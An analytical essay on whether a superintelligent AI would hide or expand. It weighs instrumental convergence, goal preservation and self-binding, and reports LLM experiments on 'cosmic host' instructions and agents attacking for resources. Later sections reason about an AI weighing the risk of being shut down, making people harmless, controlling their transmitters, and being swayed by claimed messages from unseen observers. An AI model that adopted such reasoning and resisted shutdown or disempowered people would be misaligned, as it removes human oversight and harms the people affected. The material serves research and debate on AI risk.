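The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that most goals would give an AI reason to expand. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin have challenged the thesis in ways relevant to whether an AI would expand or hold back.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, such as staying and expanding, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. Sia's desires can also cover how an outcome comes about. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations for conquest.

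Gallow finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for 100 days, and the game ends when it takes one. Only one of its 100 possible plans takes the first day's prize, so Sia will probably wait. The same bias can favor risk. If Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again after each round it survives, most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette. Expansion resembles both games, since a launch ends the option of never launching but opens up many new decisions for an AI that survives it.

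Critics reply that comparing complete plans in pairs misses what the plans have in common. Suppose an AI could pursue any of 1,000 projects, and 990 of them require a second star system. If each project is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a 99 per cent chance that the favorite begins with sending out probes. Gallow answers that anyone who rejects the result should say which distribution of desires to use instead. This is fair, and training might supply an answer, since people would not choose an AI's goals at random. But nobody yet knows what distribution of desires training would produce in an AI able to cross the Galaxy.

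The other challenge concerns how much an agent needs. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action promotes a goal only compared with some alternative. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but an AI will rarely face that choice. The case for danger depends on extreme resources being better than moderate ones, which Sharadin thinks is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

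A home system would be more than enough for goals like these. The harder cases are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Even for those that are, Sharadin argues, having extreme resources is different from pursuing them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in ways that a modest plan cannot.

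The second reply is weak when the prize is a billion times as large. Sharadin has in mind failures like the 10 per cent risk of destruction in the running example, but a linear AI should accept that risk easily. The first reply is stronger, but an AI with many satiable goals and one open-ended goal might still expand, for the reason given above. Thorstad observes that agents have several goals. This means a scruple can restrain an AI that would otherwise expand, but also that even a weak open-ended goal can outweigh many satisfied ones.

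Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. Suppose a stronger position would let an agent bring about everything it can bring about now, and also improve the odds of whichever outcome it prefers. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then accept some risk to reach that position. But the acceptable risk may be very small, and the nearly satisfied AI in the table should expand only if its chance of destruction would then be less than about 0.8 per cent. The theorem also doesn't settle whether to stay or expand, because an AI has to stay to have a 99.9 per cent chance of survival but has to expand to have any chance of a billion star systems.

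### Very small chances of enormous loss

An AI could also hold back because of a danger it thinks almost impossible. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that a hidden power would punish expansion with a loss a quadrillion times the value of home. The expected loss is 1,000 times the value of home, which outweighs everything a contented AI could gain. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, someone can always imagine a punishment large enough to outweigh any gain.

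As with unknown cosmic norms, the AI can imagine an opposite threat that cancels the first. A hostile observer might leave strong neighbors alone and exploit weak ones. If this observer would inflict the same loss and is even 1 per cent more likely than the first, the AI should expand. The decision would then depend on a probability difference of one in 100 trillion, which no one could estimate.

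An AI that applied the survival axiom in *Dark Forest Theory* to every gamble would always choose the option with the best odds of survival. Its behavior would be especially sensitive to small changes in its estimates of those odds. It might hide for a million years and then conquer the Galaxy because an estimate had changed very slightly.

Most of the difficulty goes away if the AI's goals limit how good or bad an outcome can be. The nearly satisfied AI can lose at most what it has, so a one-in-a-trillion threat matters to it about a trillionth as much as the certain loss of its whole future. It can therefore ignore both imaginary observers and still take a 10 per cent risk seriously.

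Opposed threats are easier to weigh when they are reasonably likely, because the AI may have evidence about them. In the running example, suppose there is an additional chance x that somebody destroys the AI if it stays small but would have left it alone if it had grown. The nearly satisfied AI should still stay home if x is below about 9 per cent. It could try to estimate x from how weapons and defences work, but it could not learn from physics alone whether a neighbor would attack.

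### Waiting to learn

If an AI can't yet estimate these risks, it might study them before it acts. Tarsney draws on Good's theorem, which shows that gathering information never leaves an expected-utility maximizer worse off if gathering it has no downside, since it can still do what it would have done anyway. Waiting does have downsides, but an AI can stop waiting at any time, whereas it can't call back a broadcast and may be unable to catch a probe it has launched.

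How long the AI should wait depends on what it expects to learn. Suppose that the whole 10 per cent risk comes from a 10 per cent chance that a hostile watcher exists, and that the AI would otherwise meet its neighbors after a billion years. If study could reveal only whether the watcher exists, a linear AI would have a one in ten chance of learning that it should stay home. It would then keep one star system, which is almost nothing compared with the billion it hopes for. By the earlier formula for lost volume, this gain would justify a wait of about two weeks.

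Study would be worth far more if it could show the AI how to expand without being attacked, because the AI would be certain of getting the billion systems. That would justify a wait of up to about 35 million years, ignoring dangers at home. A resource-hungry AI might therefore wait a very long time to develop quiet probes and good defences, but only a short time to survey the sky. The nearly satisfied AI would gain from either kind of study and lose almost nothing by waiting.

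Neither result supports staying home forever. That would make sense only if the AI expects the danger to stay above its limit no matter what it learns, or if it can already get everything it wants at home.

An AI could decide in advance what would end the wait. One that gets 95 per cent of its possible value at home should expand once the risk falls below about 5 per cent. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and then sees an old, conspicuous civilization that a hostile watcher would have had an 80 per cent chance of destroying. The probability that there is such a watcher falls to

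(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent

and the AI should go. An AI that gets 99.3 per cent of its possible value at home should still wait.

Other discoveries could change the estimate. Evidence that life begins extremely rarely would make neighbors less likely, and a working defence against fast projectiles would reduce the danger from them. The AI could also send a small probe to a distant star and have it broadcast from there, to see whether anything attacked. The test would take thousands of years, and an attacker might be able to trace the probe home.

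More years of silence would give an AI little reason to stop waiting, because an empty sky barely changes the odds that hidden civilizations are nearby. An AI that waited for proof of safety could wait indefinitely. Bostrom draws a related distinction between pauses in AI development. A developer with a year's lead that stops for six months to check its safety measures will eventually resume, because its competitors are catching up. But a worldwide moratorium could strengthen the opinions and institutions that produced it, and so keep being extended. An AI's wait could also keep being extended if the AI left the decision to a part of itself whose only task was to find dangers.

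### Keeping copies and successors to the policy

An AI that plans to wait a million years must also expect its later versions to agree. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires will tend to favor keeping them. In the simplest case, Sia can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its desires, but is certain to pick one particular outcome if it changes them. If the values of these three possible results are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the best one requires keeping its desires two-thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI's present caution is weak evidence of what it will want after many upgrades.

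As with splinter groups, one defector can end a policy of staying unexpanded. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the policy in each generation, then with 1,000 copies and 1,000 generations, the chance that no copy ever abandons it is about 37 per cent. A copy could keep the AI's values and still defect if it also had a slight preference for more stars, with no limit on how many.

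Gallow notes that an agent may be able to bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. An AI could dismantle its launchers or build successors that cannot design new ones, and it might want to do this even if it trusted its own judgment. In another example, a reliable predictor gives an agent called Sia 100 paperclips if it foresees that Sia will later hand one back. If Sia learns the prediction before deciding, it will have no reason to hand one back, so it should expect to receive nothing. If Sia uses evidential decision theory and cannot bind itself, it should give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. It will then hand one back and end up with nine. If it could commit itself at the start, it would keep 99.

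An AI might be in a similar position if powerful observers rewarded newcomers that they predicted would show restraint. If the AI learned that nobody could punish it, it would lose its reason for restraint, and accurate observers would have foreseen this. It might therefore do better by committing to restraint before investigating whether anyone could punish it.

If an AI permanently committed to not expanding, it could not use anything it learned later to change that decision. It could keep most of the benefit of waiting by locking its launchers for 10,000 years, or until the estimated risk fell below a set figure. It would still need to stop any successor that wanted to leave from tampering with the estimate.

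## How language models reason about it, and whether the fear would protect people

Researchers can't yet observe an AI choosing between hiding and expanding across the Galaxy, but they can ask today's language models what such an AI ought to do. The 2026 project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could make models give weight to the wishes of Bostrom's cosmic host.

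### Instructions that mention a cosmic host

The author began with 37 clauses modelled on principles the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Language models then represented six moral viewpoints, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a delegate for the cosmic host, and proposed amendments to each clause. Another model merged the results into instructions for a superintelligent AI. In one version, the confidence that a cosmic host exists was 10 per cent, and in another it was 90 per cent. The versions discussed here also drew on evidential cooperation in large worlds.

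The test consisted of 30 moral dilemmas that language models wrote using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, the tested model had to prioritize human welfare, reducing suffering or the host's preferences. Most models completed the set three times under each condition.

Without added instructions, models rarely put the host first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 0 to 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53 per cent of the time and reducing suffering 40 per cent. The two GPT models mostly chose reducing suffering.

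The 90 per cent version changed some models much more than others:

| Model | Change in how often it put the host first |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | +17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 points |

GPT-5.1 put the host first less often than before. Gemini 3 Pro preview shifted the most of any model in the table but still ranked the host last in 53 per cent of its answers.

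The samples are small. Each dilemma accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so Gemini's shift equals about five dilemmas and Opus 4.6's equals one. The 10 per cent version also lowered Gemini's figure by 15 points, to about 3 per cent. The lower probability might explain that drop, but that version also gave more weight to human welfare, which could have had the same effect.

### The same test without the aliens

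A model might choose the host because it follows the argument, or because its instructions repeatedly mention aliens and simulations. To separate these explanations, the author wrote instructions that didn't mention aliens or simulations, and told the model only to choose policies that would work well if many similar agents adopted them and to keep its commitments.

Gemini 3 Pro preview now put the host first 25 points more often than with no instructions, a larger shift than the cosmic version had produced. The increase was 26 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro preview and 20 for OLMo. This suggests instructions can lead the models to favor the host without mentioning aliens. But the new instructions also left out a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which may have made the host's preferences easier to choose.

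One dilemma shows how much that rule could matter. Following the host meant tolerating the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings. Several models accepted this without instructions but refused when given the 90 per cent version, which contained the rule. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 argued that accepting such suffering would destroy the basis for cooperation between distant agents.

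The models also answered 81 questions from a 2024 dataset by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, about cases in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy has done. The 90 per cent version moved Gemini 3 Pro preview's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.5's answers moved 12 points, though it had barely shifted towards the host, so a model's answers can move towards the reasoning without moving much towards the conclusion. OLMo's answers moved away from evidential decision theory even though it chose the host more often, which makes it doubtful that it was following the argument.

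Google retired Gemini 3 Pro preview in March 2026. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, put the host first less often and human welfare first more often, both with no instructions and with the 90 per cent version. A single update therefore weakened the tendency, and newer models have since replaced all those in the experiment. The tests put the instructions in a prompt, and training a model on the same text might have a different effect.

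### What the models said about hiding

The project includes 12 long conversations totaling 448 turns. In seven of them, two copies of one model discussed Bostrom's paper. The other five were among Gemini 3 Pro preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

When the two-copy conversations turned to contact with aliens, the models tended to advise against broadcasting and aggressive expansion, and to prefer developing at home before reaching outward. Gemini warned that an AI trained to expect a cooperative universe might find itself in a dark forest, where proposing trade would reveal its location.

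The advice depended partly on what the models had read. Two copies of Gemini that had a summary of Bostrom's paper agreed on a strategy they called the "Submarine", while two that had the full text ended up disagreeing over whether to be a visible "Lighthouse" or an inconspicuous "Moss". In another conversation, the author asked one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host than the other, but that copy had largely given up the position by about the 24th turn.

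The models also did not stay on the subject. A panel without the cosmic instructions never raised cooperation with distant agents. Another panel had the 90 per cent version but no moderator, and its discussion had drifted towards human institutions and governance after about 20 of its 60 turns.

Gemini also misread the probability it was supposed to use. In two panels with the 10 per cent version, it wrote that the instructions expressed about 90 per cent confidence and invented wording to support this. The other two models corrected it with quotations. It eventually accepted the correction in one panel but accused them of hallucinating in the other. The case for restraint depends on weighing probabilities, so advice from a model that gets the stated probability wrong is of little use.

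### From advice to behavior

A model loses nothing by recommending restraint in a conversation. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead had language models run simulated civilizations that could hide, fight or cooperate, with messages taking longer to reach more distant civilizations. But each civilization had a worldview (pacifism, militarism or isolationism), and a second model rejected decisions that did not fit it. A civilization could change its worldview, but one that hid while it was isolationist was mostly following its instructions.

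Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no explicit survival goal. The agents died when they ran out of energy, and they could gather resources, share, reproduce or attack. When resources were plentiful, they reproduced and shared. Under extreme conditions, agents running on several models killed others for resources, with attack rates of over 80 per cent. One of those models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older relative of the model that advised restraint in conversation. Because the simulation had no light-speed delays, it is a poor guide to war between stars and more relevant to how an AI worried about its survival might treat whoever is nearby.

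Cuhel, Za and Panos tested the kind of cooperation that Bostrom's argument depends on. Their paper, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Evidential cooperation with aliens would require the same willingness, but an AI would have far less evidence that its choices were correlated with the aliens' choices.

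Cuhel and colleagues also found large differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations reason similarly about competition but vary in how much they cooperate. The behavior of one version of Gemini is therefore weak evidence about other models, and weaker still about an AI able to settle other stars.

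Two follow-ups in the cosmic-host project could help distinguish reasoning from imitation. One uses games to test whether the instructions change what models do as well as what they recommend. The other, *Activation Space Viewer*, compares a Qwen model's internal activity as it processes evidential and causal answers to 350 pairs of prompts.

### A message to AIs that people no longer control

Some writers hope that worry about unseen observers could protect humanity if other safeguards failed. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021, with an earlier version posted in 2017) addresses the AI directly and offers around 40 reasons not to exterminate people. It is written mainly for a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself and is beyond human control but is not yet superintelligent.

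Several of the reasons involve aliens. They might already be watching from within the solar system, as in something like the zoo hypothesis, and might punish an AI that destroyed the civilization they were preserving. More distant aliens might later judge the AI's trustworthiness by how it had treated its creators. An AI might also keep humans alive to trade information about them with alien AIs, or to study them and predict what other AIs it might meet. Turchin puts the probability that aliens are already here below 1 per cent, and other parts of the message rely more on the possibility that the AI is in a simulation that tests its behavior.

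The argument can work with such low probabilities because sparing people would require so little. Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, while the Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much. In the message, he asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on human welfare. If the AI sees one chance in 10,000 that observers would destroy it for killing everyone, avoiding that risk is worth 100 times what he asks it to spend.

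Some other observer might punish the AI for keeping people alive, so opposite threats might cancel out, as they can with unknown cosmic norms. Turchin answers that the two choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can change its mind later, which it cannot do after killing them. This is a good reply as long as people cannot harm the AI in the meantime.

A Young AI's position is different because people might still be able to turn it off. If it puts the chance of that at 1 per cent, a one-in-10,000 risk from aliens is too small to outweigh it. Turchin argues that attempting mass murder would provoke more resistance, that a Young AI would still need people to run its power supply, and that it would do better to make itself indestructible. The first two reasons don't involve aliens, and at this stage they probably protect people more than fear of aliens does.

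Turchin estimates a chance of about 1 per cent that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer, and calls it a last line of defence. One reader objected that an AI would discount arguments from someone with an obvious motive for making them. Turchin replied that some of the arguments do not depend on the writer's motives. This is true of the estimate of the habitat's weight, but not of claims that only the writer could confirm.

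The message could also do harm if the AI was already well disposed. Turchin acknowledges that an AI which believed it was in a simulation might stop serving its makers and try to please imaginary ones. The cosmic-host experiments give some reason to take this seriously, because the 90 per cent instructions made Claude Opus 4.5 choose human welfare 18 points less often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 14 points less often. However, most of the change in Opus 4.5 was towards choosing to reduce suffering.

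### Humans as allies

A more recent proposal is that an AI facing hostile aliens should keep humans as allies, for three reasons. First, faster technological progress now improves the odds of surviving a later attack. Second, biological and artificial minds have different strengths, and evolution may have made living minds harder for an enemy to predict. Third, the AI and humanity could build trust through a long history of not destroying each other. Newly arrived aliens could not quickly copy that history, and a betrayal would wipe out the trust it had built.

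The proposal excludes AIs with arbitrary goals, such as making paperclips, on the grounds that they do not consider their own survival. This exclusion is too broad, because a destroyed AI cannot make paperclips.

The second reason is the weakest. An AI that wanted to be unpredictable could use a random number generator, and one that wanted biological minds might design better ones. But the benefit need not be large. Suppose the chance of a war with aliens is 10 per cent, and human help would raise the AI's chance of surviving it from 60 to 61 per cent. Human allies then add 0.1 percentage points to the AI's overall chance of survival. If the AI's goal is linear in resources, this gain is worth about 1,000 times as much as the millionth of its resources that Turchin asks for.

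It is still only a tenth as large as a 1 per cent risk that people will shut the AI down. In both proposals, then, the AI has good reason to make people harmless and then keep them alive. People might survive under such an AI without having any say in what it did.

Critics of appeals like Turchin's point out that the arguments may give an AI reason to preserve some humans, but far fewer than are alive now. Others worry that the survivors' lives might not be worth living. Turchin tries to rule this out by defining minimal benevolence to include freedom and the prevention of unbearable suffering, but an AI acting from fear would provide only what it thought the observers required.

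### How long the fear would last

Turchin recognizes that benevolence an AI shows only to impress an observer will "turn off as soon as the peer control disappears". The AI would have a reason to find out whether anyone was watching. If it initially put the chance of punishment at one in 10,000 and its research reduced this a thousandfold, the remaining chance would be one in 10 million, too low to justify using a millionth of its resources on people.

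Searching the sky would probably not reduce the fear much, because silence is weak evidence against hidden civilizations. But a civilization hundreds of light years away would struggle to see how an AI treated the people on Earth. The observers best placed to judge would be in the solar system, which is also where the AI could search most thoroughly. The AI would find it much harder to rule out that someone was simulating it.

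Turchin replies that an AI's reasons for killing people would fade too. Once it had settled much of the Galaxy, the atoms on Earth would be worth almost nothing to it, and people could no longer threaten it. This is plausible for an AI that expands, but one that stays home for fear of aliens never reaches that stage.

Fear might also lead the AI to arm itself, and the defensive land grab is a larger-scale version of this. In the ally proposal, falling behind in defensive technology is a danger to weigh against that of a misaligned AI. If that danger is serious, it is a reason to build powerful AI sooner. The grabby-aliens model gives little support for hurrying, since it puts a meeting with another expanding civilization at least 200 million years away in most cases. A 30-year delay would use up 0.000015 per cent of that time. If a much older civilization were already nearby, 30 years of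 extra progress would be unlikely to be enough to catch up.

### Living beside an AI that hides

An AI confined to Earth could still do people great harm, and might have more reason to do so than one that expanded. Turchin estimates how little people would take from an AI by assuming that it can use the rest of the solar system. If an AI tried to stay quiet by limiting all activity on Earth to ten times humanity's present power use, people living as they do now would use a tenth of that power, 100,000 times the share Turchin asks for. If the AI captured all the Sun's light instead, the same people would use about one part in 19 trillion.

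The hidden AI could reduce this by cutting people's energy use or keeping fewer of them, or it might decide that records of them were enough. Turchin suggests that an AI determined to kill humanity should at least freeze or scan people's brains so that it could bring them back later. An AI that wanted humans only for future trade might find that sufficient.

A hiding AI would also have reason to stop people from broadcasting or launching probes, since its silence achieves little if people keep using planetary radar. This is an inference from the case for hiding; neither Turchin nor the ally proposal makes the claim. Suppose 1,000 groups could each build a powerful transmitter, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of using it. The chance of at least one group transmitting would be about 10 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within 50 years. To prevent this, the AI would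 need permanent control over large transmitters and space launches, and perhaps over anyone who knew how to build them.

Killing everyone would be a more certain solution, but it could attract attention. Kent observes that a planet going dark is a clue, and anyone already watching Earth might notice its radio signals and pollution stop. An AI that hides behind ordinary human activity, as Dhillon's does, also has a reason to keep real humans alive. These reasons protect people only until the AI can imitate the signs of human life or fade them out slowly enough not to alarm anyone.

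### Who speaks for the unseen authorities

An AI that defers to beings it cannot see may also defer to people who claim to represent them. In one of the conversations, Gemini called this the "False God Exploit". Somebody could invent a message from aliens, or announce that the simulation's owners wanted a rival group destroyed. The AI might consider the claim unlikely but still act on it because the threatened punishment was so large.

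Near the end of Turchin's message to the AI, Turchin lists several claims and says that at least one is true. One is that Turchin is a messenger from the simulation's owners, and another is that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. Turchin says the list is meant to stop others from using the same method for selfish ends. But anybody could publish the same list under another name, and the AI would have no obvious way to tell which messenger to believe. If it ignored all such claims, it would also ignore this part of Turchin's message.

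An AI whose goals limit how good or bad an outcome can be would be much harder to manipulate in this way. The AI could also demand evidence that people would find hard to fake, such as a signal it could trace to another star. As a further precaution, it could let worries about unseen observers stop it from doing something drastic, but never justify doing it. Someone posing as a messenger could still persuade the AI to leave its launchers switched off, but could not use the threat of alien punishment to turn it against other people.
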